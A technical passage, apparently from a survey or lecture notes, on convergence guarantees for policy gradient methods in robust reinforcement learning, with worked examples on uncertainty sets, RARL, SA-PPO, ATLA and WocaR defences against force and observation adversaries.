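In a single choice between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0, the gradient for the better action's score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing that action. At $p = 0.001$ the gradient is about 0.001, although the policy's expected reward is 0.999 below the maximum. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the policy needs about 500 updates to reach $p = 0.5$. From $p = 0.0001$, it needs about 5,000. If the probabilities themselves are the parameters, one update with the same step size is enough from either starting point.

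Softmax training still approaches the optimum in this example, but how long it takes depends on how strongly the initial policy favoured the wrong action. An engineer can therefore infer little about training time from convergence to a global optimum alone. An entropy bonus helps by discouraging very small probabilities, but it also changes the objective.

A neural network raises a different problem because it shares parameters across states. In the two-choice task, suppose the policy must choose A with the same probability $p$ in every state. From the usual start, its expected return is $p^2 + 0.5(1-p)^2$. This is 0.5 at $p = 0$ and 1 at $p = 1$, but it initially falls as $p$ rises from 0. Starting a tenth of the runs in each later state no longer helps, because the gain in the state after A is smaller than the loss elsewhere, so the return still falls as $p$ moves away from 0.

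For log-linear and neural policy classes, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues therefore prove "agnostic" results, which do not assume that the class contains the optimal policy. The trained policy's performance depends on the error in estimating values from samples, the error from the limited class of policies, and how well the training runs cover the states that matter.

These results do not prove that PPO converges with a neural network. PPO's first update on a new batch follows the usual policy gradient, because the ratio between new and old probabilities is 1. Its later updates on that batch follow the gradient of the clipped objective, so a theorem about plain gradient ascent does not directly apply. Jarne Ornia and colleagues' convergence theorem for LRPG assumes that an algorithm such as A2C or PPO converges to a local or global optimum. For the large networks common in robotics, then,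 standard training may have no proven convergence guarantee for a robust method to preserve.

### Do the guarantees vanish?

Jarne Ornia and colleagues state in their introduction, without proof, that formal convergence guarantees "vanish under regularization and adversarial approaches". Two arguments support this claim.

First, a new objective has new stationary points. In example B, where an agent must tell two states apart, the nominal return is $5 + 5d$, where $d$ measures how strongly the agent's behaviour depends on its reading. A designer who wants less dependence might subtract a penalty of $5d^2$. Gradient ascent easily reaches the maximum of the penalised objective at $d = 0.5$, but the nominal return there is 7.5 instead of 10.

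Part of the nominal guarantee survives in this case. If a penalty lies between 0 and some maximum $M$ for every policy, the best policy for the penalised objective loses at most $M$ in nominal return. If it lost more, the nominally optimal policy would score higher on that objective even with the full penalty subtracted. In the example, $M$ is 5 and the actual loss is 2.5. This argument assumes that the algorithm finds the global optimum of the penalised objective, but a penalty on a neural network's outputs may create local peaks that prevent this.

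When an adversary learns at the same time as the agent, gradient updates can move both away from the solution. Let the agent choose a number $a$ and the adversary a number $b$, both between −1 and 1, and let the agent's return be $ab$. The agent's safest choice is $a = 0$. Suppose both start near zero and take simultaneous gradient steps with a step size of 0.1, the agent to raise the return and the adversary to lower it. Each update multiplies their squared distance from the solution, $(0,0)$, by 1.01. After 100 updates they have circled it about one and a half times and are 64% further away.

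The cycling comes from how the two sides take turns. If the adversary finds its best reply before each agent update, the agent's return becomes $-|a|$, and gradient ascent with shrinking steps leads to $a = 0$. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) use such a scheme in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, where an inner loop searches for the worst transition model and an outer loop improves the policy against it. They acknowledge that interleaving the two updates can be faster but may cause oscillation, which different step sizes for the two sides can reduce.

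Solving the inner problem reduces the game to maximising one function, the worst-case return. Whether that function has bad local maxima still depends on the uncertainty set.

### Uncertainty sets and rectangularity

An uncertainty set is rectangular if the adversary can choose the worst case for each part of the model separately. Suppose one half of the walkway is icy but nobody knows which, so there are two possible models. A robot steering in the icy half falls with probability 0.02. The robot alternates between the halves, so it meets the ice on every second step, and its return is about 50 in either model.

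A rectangular set that contains both models must also contain the model with ice on both halves, because the adversary can pick the surface for each half separately. The robot's worst-case return then drops to about 34. Rectangularity makes the robust problem easier to solve, but the resulting policy can end up guarding against combinations the designer knows are impossible.

Researchers use several versions:

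- In an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, the adversary chooses a transition distribution separately for every pair of state and action.
- In an $s$-rectangular set, it chooses separately for each state but must fix the distributions for all actions there together. It can then have a limited budget of harm to divide among the actions.
- In an $r$-rectangular set, each transition distribution is a known mixture of $r$ underlying factors, and the adversary chooses each factor separately. One choice can affect many states at once.

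The last two extend the $(s,a)$ version, and neither is a special case of the other. With any of these structures, dynamic programming, which works out values state by state, can find a near-optimal robust policy in polynomial time. Without such structure, even computing the worst-case return of one given policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

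### A global guarantee for contaminated transitions

Wang and Zou (2022) presented their method in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* as the first policy gradient method for robust reinforcement learning with a proof of global optimality and a rate. They use an $(s,a)$-rectangular set called R-contamination. With a small probability $\beta$, an adversary may send the agent to any state it likes. The worst expected value of the next state is then

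$$(1-\beta)\sum_y P(y \mid x,u)\,V(y) + \beta \min_y V(y)$$

The walkway robot's worst state is "fallen", which has a value of zero. With $\beta = 0.01$, the robot's worst-case return is about 50.

The minimum in the worst-case return makes it non-differentiable at some policies, so Wang and Zou use subgradients, which replace the gradient where it doesn't exist. They prove that the worst-case return satisfies gradient domination with the same constant $D$ as an ordinary MDP. Their algorithm therefore converges to the global optimum if the action probabilities are the parameters and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

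To obtain a rate, they replace the minimum with a smooth approximation. A closer approximation has sharper bends and needs smaller steps. With the best trade-off between the two, reaching an error of $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^3$ updates, compared with $1/\Delta^2$ in the non-robust analysis they use as a baseline. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many updates instead of four.

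These rates assume exact gradients. Wang and Zou also give a version that learns from samples of the nominal model alone, which is possible because the formula uses only nominal transitions and the lowest of the agent's own value estimates. Their proof requires on the order of $1/\Delta^7$ samples to reach error $\Delta$, so halving the error requires 128 times as many samples. In their simulations on small random tasks and a taxi task, the robust policies had better worst-case values than policies trained with ordinary policy gradient. They also tried neural networks, which the rate does not cover.

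R-contamination is a mild test of the theory because, as Wang, Xu and colleagues point out, it is equivalent to an ordinary MDP with a smaller discount factor. The term $\beta \min_y V(y)$ is the same for every action, so it does not affect which one is best. Dropping it leaves the ordinary problem with $\gamma$ replaced by $\gamma(1-\beta)$, which is 0.9801 for the robot, so the robust agent gives less weight to the distant future.

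### Two models can create a trap

Later papers claimed a similar guarantee for far more general uncertainty sets. Kitamura and colleagues disprove this claim with an example that has only two transition models. The example has three states, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_+$. Leaving $x_+$ has cost 1, every other step has cost 0, and the objective is to minimise the discounted cost.

| State | Action | Next state, model 1 | Next state, model 2 |
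|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $u_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $x_1$ | $u_2$ | $x_+$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | $u_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $x_2$ | $u_2$ | $x_2$ | $x_+$ |
| $x_+$ | either | $x_2$ | $x_1$ |

Runs start in $x_1$ or $x_2$ with probability 0.45 each and in $x_+$ with probability 0.1. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. Runs can start in any state, so the coverage condition holds.

An agent that always plays $u_1$ never enters $x_+$ in either model. It incurs a cost only when a run starts in $x_+$, so its expected cost is 0.1.

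An agent that always plays $u_2$ does worse. In model 1, a run that starts in $x_1$ goes to $x_+$, one step later incurs a cost of 1, and then stays in $x_2$ forever. The expected cost is $0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.505$. Model 2 is the same with $x_1$ and $x_2$ exchanged, so the worst-case cost is also 0.505.

The agent would do better to switch from $u_2$ to $u_1$ everywhere, but small steps in that direction make things worse. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of playing $u_1$ in $x_1$ and $x_2$. Near $p = q = 0$, the costs are approximately

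- model 1: $0.505 - 0.04p + 7.33q$
- model 2: $0.505 + 7.33p - 0.04q$

In model 1, raising $p$ lowers the cost slightly because it delays the move to $x_+$. Raising $q$ increases the cost a lot because it moves an agent that was safe in $x_2$ back to $x_1$, where it will probably play $u_2$ and incur more cost. In model 2, $p$ and $q$ swap roles. The average of the two models' costs rises by about $3.64(p+q)$, and the worst-case cost is at least the average, so every small change raises the worst-case cost.

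When both probabilities increase together, the barrier is large. The worst-case cost rises from 0.505 at $p = q = 0$ to 0.58 at 0.01, 1.11 at 0.1 and 1.94 at 0.5, then falls to 0.1 at 1. Kitamura and colleagues prove that subgradient descent started from "always $u_2$" stays close to that policy forever if the step size is small enough.

In a single MDP, a suboptimal policy always has some action with a positive advantage, and making that action more probable improves the policy. Here each model has such an action, but the action that helps in one model does harm in the other. Two earlier proofs did not account for this conflict. One of them, which Kitamura co-wrote, showed that the gradient of each worst-case model points to an improvement, then wrongly assumed that every average of those gradients does too, although slopes of −1 and +1, for example, average to zero.

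Making the uncertainty set $(s,a)$-rectangular removes the trap. The adversary can then make $u_2$ lead to $x_+$ from both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so "always $u_2$" has a cost of about 4.8, and any shift towards $u_1$ lowers it. However, neither original model contains both of these transitions.

### A claimed rate that fails on this example

Wang, Xu and colleagues claim that their double-loop method reaches a global optimum in about $1/\Delta$ updates, even for non-rectangular sets, if a separate solver handles the inner problem. With two models this is easy, because a program can evaluate the policy in each and take the worse result. Their theorem also requires the step size to grow by at least a constant factor at each update, so before long every update jumps all the way to the actions that are best against the latest worst model.

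Suppose the method, in its squared-distance form, starts from "always $u_2$" with a large first step, and the inner loop returns model 1. The update changes the action in $x_1$ to $u_1$ and leaves $u_2$ in $x_2$. Model 2 is now the worst model, and under it the agent cycles through all three states at a cost of about 3.2. The next update reverses both actions, which makes model 1 the worst, again at a cost of about 3.2. The method then alternates between these two policies forever. The best policy it visits is the initial one, with a cost of 0.505, so the claimed bound fails.

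The failure does not contradict their faster rate of order $\log(1/\Delta)$ for $s$-rectangular sets, because the two-model set is not $s$-rectangular. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that gradient domination holds for $s$-rectangular sets, but list the question as open.

### Hard for every algorithm

Kitamura and colleagues also show that no algorithm can solve all such problems efficiently unless P = NP, though a better optimiser might escape this trap. They prove this by translating 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a robust MDP. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause can be satisfied in any of three ways.

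Each clause becomes one transition model. The adversary picks a clause, and the agent picks one of that clause's three variables and declares it true or false. If the declaration satisfies the clause, the cost is zero. Otherwise, it leads to a permanent cost of 1 per step. The agent's policy for a variable is the same whichever clause the adversary picked, so a policy with zero worst-case cost must satisfy all the clauses.

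If no assignment works, every policy has a worst-case cost of at least $0.5\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 48.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. Even finding a policy within 48 points of the best is therefore NP-hard in general, although computing the worst-case cost and its subgradient for any given policy is fast.

The problem is NP-hard even if the transition set is $(s,a)$-rectangular, when the adversary chooses among a finite list of cost functions that each apply to the whole task. The same construction shows that it can be NP-hard to decide whether any policy satisfies several robust constraints at once.

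### When robust training keeps a guarantee

Kitamura and colleagues prove that either of two conditions restores gradient domination, with the same constant $D$, provided every state is a starting state.

One condition is that each policy has a single worst transition model. The adversary may still choose among several reward functions, so the result covers tasks in which only the rewards are uncertain. It also covers some methods that penalise the adversary for departing from the nominal model. For example, the adversary has a unique best response if it chooses transitions separately for each state and action and its penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. That response raises the nominal probabilities of next states that are worse for the policy. A large enough penalty of another kind gives a unique worst model even for convex sets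 that are not rectangular, but it also keeps the adversary close to the nominal model. Regularisation can thus help to preserve a guarantee when it applies to the adversary, although Jarne Ornia and colleagues blame it for destroying guarantees.

The other condition is that one of the worst models gives a cost at least as high as the others for every state and action. An action that improves the policy in that model then improves it in all of them, so the conflict in the two-model example cannot arise. Both $(s,a)$-rectangular and $r$-rectangular sets meet this condition.

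Under either condition, subgradient descent finds a policy within $\Delta$ of the best worst-case value after $O(1/\Delta^4)$ updates, compared with $O(1/\Delta)$ for an ordinary MDP. The robust bound also contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{36}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The bound shows that the number of updates grows polynomially, but it does not predict how long training takes.

The claim that guarantees vanish is therefore too broad for convergence, but largely right for nominal return. A method that provably finds the best worst-case policy may find one like the sensor-ignoring policy in example B, which earns half the optimal nominal return. The robust theorems also do not cover an adversary that falsifies observations, the disturbance Jarne Ornia and colleagues study.

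In the table, $\Delta$ is the distance from the best value of the stated objective. "Full coverage" means every state has a positive starting probability. The rates assume exact gradients unless the table mentions samples.

| Objective | Assumptions | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal return | Tabular policy with probabilities as parameters, full coverage | Global optimum, in order $1/\Delta$ updates |
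| Nominal return | Log-linear or neural policy class | A result that depends on estimation error, the limits of the class and exploration |
| Nominal return | PPO with a neural network | Nothing from these theorems; Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume convergence |
| Worst-case return, R-contamination | Tabular policy, full coverage | Global optimum; order $1/\Delta^3$ updates for the smoothed method, or $1/\Delta^7$ samples (Wang and Zou) |
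| Worst-case return, $(s,a)$- or $r$-rectangular transitions | Tabular policy, full coverage, known rewards | Global optimum, in order $1/\Delta^4$ updates (Kitamura and colleagues) |
| Worst-case return, only rewards uncertain | Tabular policy, full coverage | Global optimum, in order $1/\Delta^4$ updates (Kitamura and colleagues) |
| Worst-case return, $s$-rectangular transitions | Tabular policy, full coverage | Dynamic programming solves it; gradient domination is an open question |
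| Worst-case return, finite list of transition models | No rectangularity | No general guarantee: descent can stall, and a near-optimal policy can be NP-hard to find |

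## Training against an adversary

Engineers who train large neural networks fall outside the convergence theorems for tabular policies, but they can still pursue worst-case return by giving the agent an opponent. Adversarial training adds a second policy, $\nu$, which interferes with the agent within stated limits. If $J(\pi,\nu)$ is the agent's expected discounted return under that interference, the objective is

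$$\max_\pi \min_\nu J(\pi,\nu)$$

The inner minimum is the worst-case return of $\pi$, and the agent looks for the policy that maximises it. Most methods approximate this search by training the agent's and the adversary's policies in turn. They aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own policy.

The limits on the adversary matter as much as the algorithm. If the adversary could throw the walkway robot over the edge at the first step, every policy would earn 1 and the agent would have no gradient to follow.

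### Forces on the robot

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) start from the idea in control theory that an error in the model often acts like an extra force. For example, higher friction than expected resembles a push against the direction of motion. They therefore train an adversary to push the robot, instead of listing every mass and friction coefficient that might be wrong.

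In RARL, the method of Pinto and colleagues, the agent and the adversary both see the true state at each step and act at the same time. The agent receives the task's reward and the adversary receives its negative. Training alternates between improving the agent for some iterations with the adversary fixed and improving the adversary with the agent fixed. A fixed opponent is part of the environment, so each phase is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that limits how far one update can move the policy. They keep retraining the adversary because an agent that always faced the same one could learn to counter only its particular pushes.

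The adversary can have different controls from the agent. In Hopper, it pushes the foot of a simulated one-legged robot, and in InvertedPendulum, it pushes a pole balanced on a cart. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the trained adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so that it would fall unless the cart sped up further.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with TRPO alone. When they changed the robots' mass or friction after training, the RARL policies generally kept more of their reward. On the four harder tasks, RARL also had the higher average reward without any disturbance. The best single policies were closer. RARL's best scored 5,444 against TRPO's 5,093 on HalfCheetah and 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2d, but slightly less than TRPO's best on Swimmer and Hopper. On those last two tasks, RARL's higher average must therefore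 come from fewer poor training runs. Adversarial training can raise nominal return in this way when ordinary training often stops short of the optimum, even if the robust objective would lower reward at the optimum.

The limit on the adversary's force controls the trade-off in RARL. At zero, RARL reduces to ordinary training. Higher limits make the agent train on worse outcomes, and Pinto and colleagues warn that very high ones make learning unstable. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports this problem in a driving simulation, where the RARL variants did badly on both safety and efficiency. It says the likely cause was an adversary too strong for the driver to recover from. Training went better when the adversary also received some reward for cooperating and each side learned against an average of its opponent's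 past policies.

A designer can't work out from a force limit in newtons how much reward the agent will give up to withstand that force. That depends on how much safer behaviour reduces reward in the task, which the designer usually discovers by training.

### Interference with the agent's actions

Tessler and colleagues let the adversary act through the agent's own controls. In their replacement model, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$. In their blending model, the action taken is a weighted average of the two, with weight $\alpha$ on the adversary's.

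The replacement model is easier to solve because the agent's choice has no effect on a step when the adversary takes over, so the agent never needs to randomise. The tabular algorithm for this model first finds the agent's best policy against the current adversary. It then moves the adversary a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the most harmful actions, judged by the current values. Each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, halving the error takes at most 69 rounds with $\eta = 1$ and 693 with $\eta = 0.1$. This guarantee assumes exact calculations.

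With blending, the agent may need a random policy to do best. Suppose both sides choose a number between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is one half, and the agent's reward is the absolute value of the average. If the agent always plays 1, the adversary can play −1 and reduce the reward to zero. If the agent plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, it earns 0.5 on average whatever the adversary does. Tessler and colleagues' guarantee doesn't extend to this model, so they treat their algorithm as a heuristic for it. With neural networks, the algorithm is a heuristic for both models.

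Their neural version builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a policy with no randomness by following the gradient of a learned Q-function. On Hopper, the replacement model worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15, but the blending model showed no clear trend with $\alpha$. They then tested both models on other simulated robots with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1. In most tasks, both models beat ordinary DDPG under changed conditions and with no disturbance.

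To find the source of this gain in undisturbed conditions, they collected experience without the adversary's interference but kept the robust updates. The blending version kept most of its gain, which suggests that the robust objective itself helped. The replacement version lost its gain, so it seems to have needed the unusual situations that the adversary created. The adversary plausibly helped by increasing exploration, because the replacement version also beat the baseline when it had no exploration noise of its own.

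On InvertedPendulum, however, the replacement version did worse than DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit the pendulum, or that an adversary with $\alpha = 0.1$ is too strong for a task in which one bad push drops the pole.

The value of $\alpha$ doesn't fix the loss in nominal return in advance, as a choice between two routes shows. A robot can take a narrow route of ten steps with a reward of 10 at the end, or a wide route with a reward of 8 and no edge to fall from. If the adversary takes over at any step on the narrow route, the robot falls and gets no reward. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the narrow route has an expected return of $10 \times 0.98^{10}$, or about 8.2, so the robust agent takes it and gives up no nominal return. With $\alpha = 0.03$, the expected return is about 7.4, so the agent takes the wide route and gives up 2. If the reward on the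 wide route were only 4, the agent would stay on the narrow one until $\alpha$ reached about 0.09, then switch and give up 6.

### When taking turns destabilises the system

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied RARL on linear-quadratic systems, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and both sides' actions, and the cost is quadratic. They found that alternating updates can produce a policy that destabilises even these systems if the initial policy is not robustly stable, meaning stable against every adversary worth considering.

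A one-dimensional example, constructed here to show the mechanism, starts with a robot one unit from the centre of a path. At each step its distance $z$ from the centre becomes $(a+b)z$, where the agent chooses $a$ and the adversary chooses $b$. The agent pays $z^2$ per step, and the adversary pays $4(bz)^2$ for pushing. As long as $a+b$ lies between −1 and 1, the agent's total cost minus the adversary's is

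$$C(a,b) = \frac{1-4b^2}{1-(a+b)^2}$$

The agent tries to lower $C$ and the adversary tries to raise it. With $a = 0.8$ and no adversary, the distance shrinks by a fifth at every step and $C$ is about 2.8. With an adversary, $C$ rises to 5.1 at $b = 0.1$ and 43 at $b = 0.19$. It grows without limit as $b$ approaches 0.2, where the robot stops returning to the centre. The adversary therefore has no best reply, and the agent has no finite worst-case cost to improve.

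If $a$ is strictly between −0.5 and 0.5, the adversary loses more than it gains by pushing hard. At $a = 0.4$, its best reply is $b \approx 0.195$, which gives a finite cost of 1.31. So only this narrower range is robustly stable.

Taking turns can also fail from a safe start, because the agent can destabilise the system by exploiting a badly chosen adversary. Suppose training begins at $a = 0.4$ and the adversary starts at $b = 0.55$. The adversary's penalty is then $1.21z^2$ per step, more than the agent's $z^2$, so the agent lowers $C$ by letting the robot stay away from the centre for longer. $C$ is about −2.15 at $a = 0.4$ and falls without limit as $a$ rises towards 0.45, where the robot stops returning.

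Zhang, Hu and Başar address this by starting from a robustly stable policy and using a double loop, which solves the adversary's problem before each update of the agent. They prove that this reaches the optimal cost and that the policy stays robustly stable throughout. In the example, the double loop first replaces $b = 0.55$ with the adversary's best reply, $b \approx 0.195$. The worst-case cost then falls steadily from 1.31 to 1 as the agent moves from $a = 0.4$ to $a = 0$. However, the method needs a robustly stable policy to start from. A control engineer can often calculate one for a linear system, but a neural network with random initial weights is not guaranteed to be robustly stable.

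### When no policy is best in every state

An adversary that falsifies observations poses a different problem, because it leaves the physics alone. Zhang and colleagues model it with a state-adversarial MDP. This is an ordinary MDP plus a set $B(x)$ of readings that the adversary may show when the true state is $x$. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value satisfies

$$\tilde V(x) = \min_{y \in B(x)} \sum_u \pi(y,u) \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,u)\,[R(x,u,x') + \gamma \tilde V(x')]$$

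The policy responds to the reading $y$, while the reward and the next state depend on the true state $x$. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for $\tilde V$ makes the values converge, so evaluating one policy in a small task is easy.

Choosing the best policy is harder because there may not be one that is best from every state, as example B showed. In Zhang and colleagues' own example, an agent can stay where it is or move round a ring of three states, and the adversary may show it any of the three. The reward is 1 for moving in the first state or for staying in either of the other two.

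At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that always stays earns 0 from the first state and 100 from each of the others, while an agent that tosses a coin earns 50 from all three. To earn 100 from the second and third states, a policy must always stay there. It must also always stay when it observes the first state, because the adversary can show it that state when it is actually in the second or third. It then earns 0 from the first state, where the coin toss earns 50, so no policy can match the better of the two agents in every state.

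Policy gradient training avoids the contradiction by maximising an average over starting states, but the starting distribution then determines which policy counts as robust. If 90% of runs start in the first state, always staying earns a worst-case average of 10, while the coin earns 50. If runs start equally often in each state, always staying earns about 67 and the coin still earns 50.

### From lost value to SA-PPO's penalty

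The simplest defence is to attack the agent's readings during ordinary training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this often ruined the policy. On Hopper, PPO trained with half its steps under attack averaged 174 points when tested without an attack, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO. Their alternative, state-adversarial PPO (SA-PPO), penalises the policy for changing its actions when the reading changes slightly, instead of running attacked episodes.

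The justification is a bound on how much false readings can reduce the policy's value. The total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. It is also the lowest possible probability that two draws, one from each set, will differ. Let $h$ be the largest such distance between the policy's action probabilities at any true state and at any reading the adversary may show there.

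Imagine two copies of the robot, one with true readings and one under attack. Give both the same luck in the environment, and let them choose the same action as often as their probabilities allow. They stay in the same state until their actions first differ, and the chance that this has happened by step $t$ is at most $(t+1)h$. After that, their rewards can differ by at most $2R_{\max}$ per step, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The expected loss from any starting state is therefore at most

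$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (t+1)h \cdot 2R_{\max} = \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,h$$

Zhang and colleagues derive almost the same bound from a theorem in constrained policy optimisation. Their multiplier is $2[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]R_{\max}$, which is 19,802 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, compared with 20,000 for the one above. Since the walkway robot can't lose more than 100 points, the bound is informative only if $h$ is below about 0.005. The bound gives a reason to keep $h$ small, but it's a poor estimate of the damage.

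Total variation is awkward to compute for continuous actions, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a small divergence guarantees a small distance. In robot control, a PPO network usually outputs the mean $\mu(x)$ of a normal distribution over actions, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in every state. The divergence is then half the squared shift in the mean, measured relative to the spread. If a false reading moves the mean steering command from 0.2 to 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the divergence is $\tfrac12(0.3/0.1)^2 = 4.5$.

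The bound also takes a maximum over all states, which the program can't check in a large task. SA-PPO sums over the states that the agent visits instead. The resulting penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \max_{y \in B(x)} \big(\mu(y)-\mu(x)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(y)-\mu(x)\big)$$

SA-PPO multiplies this by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from PPO's objective. In the experiments, $B(x)$ contains every reading in which each normalised coordinate is within a small radius $\delta$ of its true value.

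### Approximating the inner maximum

For each visited state, the program must find the reading in the ball that changes the action most. Ordinary gradient ascent fails if it starts at the true state, because the penalty is at its minimum of zero there and its gradient is therefore also zero.

Zhang and colleagues' first solution is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step and moves the reading back into the ball if it leaves. The noise moves the search away from the true state, and ten steps were enough in their experiments. But the search may stop at a local maximum and so underestimate how far an adversary could move the action, in which case training may leave that weakness in place.

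Zhang and colleagues' second solution, convex relaxation, calculates an upper limit on the true maximum. It replaces the curved or kinked functions inside the network with simpler bounds and follows those bounds through the layers. The true maximum can't exceed this limit, so reducing the limit gives a stronger guarantee, although the two may be far apart. For example, suppose two units always give the same output, somewhere between 0 and 0.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a crude method that bounds each unit separately must allow anything from −0.1 to 0.1. They use a tighter method that takes a few times as long as running the network normally.

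Convex relaxation also lets them certify how much an action can change. With a related Q-learning method, they could guarantee that no permitted change to the pixels would alter any action in their test runs of Pong, which also guaranteed the score. For most tasks, certifying the score is impractical because the number of possible runs can multiply at each step. If ten steps each leave two possible actions, a program may have to check 1,024 runs.

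### What the penalty weight costs

The bound behind SA-PPO limits a policy's robustness regret under attack, but not how far its nominal return falls below the best available. For example, a robot that ignores its sensor has a penalty of zero, however low its nominal return.

If the possible states form one connected region and the radius is positive, the penalty is zero at every state only if the policy takes the same action everywhere. Any two states are linked by a chain of small changes, and with zero penalty the action cannot change at any step of the chain. Every policy that reacts to its sensor therefore incurs some penalty, and the weight $\lambda$ determines how much reward is needed to offset it.

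Examples A, B and C from the discussion of robustness costs show how unpredictable the result can be. For simplicity, the penalty here is the total variation distance between the action probabilities on the two readings, $|p-q|$. The table gives the nominal return per step that the best penalised policy loses.

| Weight on the penalty | Example A | Example B | Example C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
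| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

In example A, the agent can ignore its sensor without losing reward, so no penalty weight does any harm. In example B, distinguishing the states adds 5 to the reward, and the agent stops distinguishing them entirely once the weight passes 5. In example C, going fast in the right state adds only 1, so the agent stops doing it when the weight is just above 1. Each jump happens where the penalty outweighs the reward from using the sensor, and a designer would need to know that reward to predict the jump. Multiplying every reward by ten would move the jumps to 50 and 10 without otherwise changing the task.

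The radius has a similar effect, because a larger ball makes the penalty compare actions across a wider range of situations. Neither the weight nor the radius is measured in units of reward, so researchers can't predict a policy's nominal return from these settings alone. Zhang and colleagues chose the weight for PPO from six values between 0.003 and 1. Their tuned policies kept roughly the nominal return of ordinary PPO on two robots and raised it on a third.

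### Learning the adversary

A smoother policy can still make bad decisions under false readings. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) separates two weaknesses. The neural network may change its output sharply in response to tiny changes in its input, and the policy itself may take routes where a small mistake about position is disastrous. The paper demonstrates the second weakness in a grid, using a table of actions instead of a network. The optimal agent reaches its goal easily, but an adversary allowed to shift its reported position by one square can make it run into a trap repeatedly.

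Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) aims to remove the intrinsic weakness by training the agent against the strongest adversary it can find. For a fixed agent, finding that adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary observes the true state, its action is the reading it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. A neural network outputs a change to the true reading, and the program clips that change so that the reading stays within the permitted ball. The adversary doesn't need the agent's gradients, because it only has to observe how the agent and environment respond.

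On two simulated robots, earlier attacks left the agent nearly motionless with a small positive reward, while the learned adversary made it run backwards and collect a large negative reward. Testing only with the earlier attacks would have overestimated the policy's worst-case return.

Like RARL, ATLA alternates between training the agent and training the adversary, but the agent's learning problem is harder. In RARL the agent sees its true state, so it faces an ordinary MDP while the adversary is fixed. In ATLA it sees only false readings, and earlier observations and actions can help it infer its true state. Zhang and colleagues therefore also train a policy with memory, using an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), and find it more robust than a memoryless one.

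The walkway robot shows how much memory can help. If it steers correctly once, it moves to the other half of the walkway, so afterwards it can alternate between left and right without using its sensor. Suppose it tosses a coin to choose its first action and then alternates. Half the time it falls at once, for a return of 1, and otherwise its return is 100. Its worst-case return is therefore 50.5, compared with about 2 for a memoryless robot that tosses a coin at every step.

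The ball's radius again sets the adversary's strength in ATLA. It should match the sensor faults that the agent needs to withstand, and how much performance the agent loses in return depends on whether the task offers a safer route or a way to use memory. The number of updates each side receives also matters, since an undertrained adversary makes the worst case look better than it is. The method is also slow to train. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that earlier alternating methods need twice the usual number of training steps.

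### Estimating the worst case without an opponent

The equation for $\tilde V$ suggests a way to avoid using a second policy. An adversary that falsifies readings can affect the world only by changing the agent's actions. If we can determine which actions the permitted readings could cause, and the value of each in the true state, we can take the lowest value directly.

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) uses this idea in a method called WocaR, for "worst-case-aware robust". WocaR trains a second critic to estimate the return under attack. This critic's target at each step is the observed reward plus $\gamma$ times the lowest value among the actions that an adversary could provoke in the next state. WocaR finds the range of these actions by bounding the network's output, much as SA-PPO does. The agent then learns from its ordinary experience to raise both its usual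 return and this worst-case estimate.

When the robot is in the left half of the walkway, the adversary may report either half. The robot turns right if the reading is true and left if it is false, and turning left earns 1 and ends the run. The lowest value is 1, which the program finds without training an adversary. With a neural network the result is less certain, because the second critic may be inaccurate and the bounds may include actions that no permitted reading would cause.

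Unlike SA-PPO's penalty, WocaR's worst-case estimate accounts for reward, so it doesn't fall if a false reading makes the agent switch between two equally good actions. WocaR also penalises changes in the policy's actions, but more heavily in states where the choice of action matters more.

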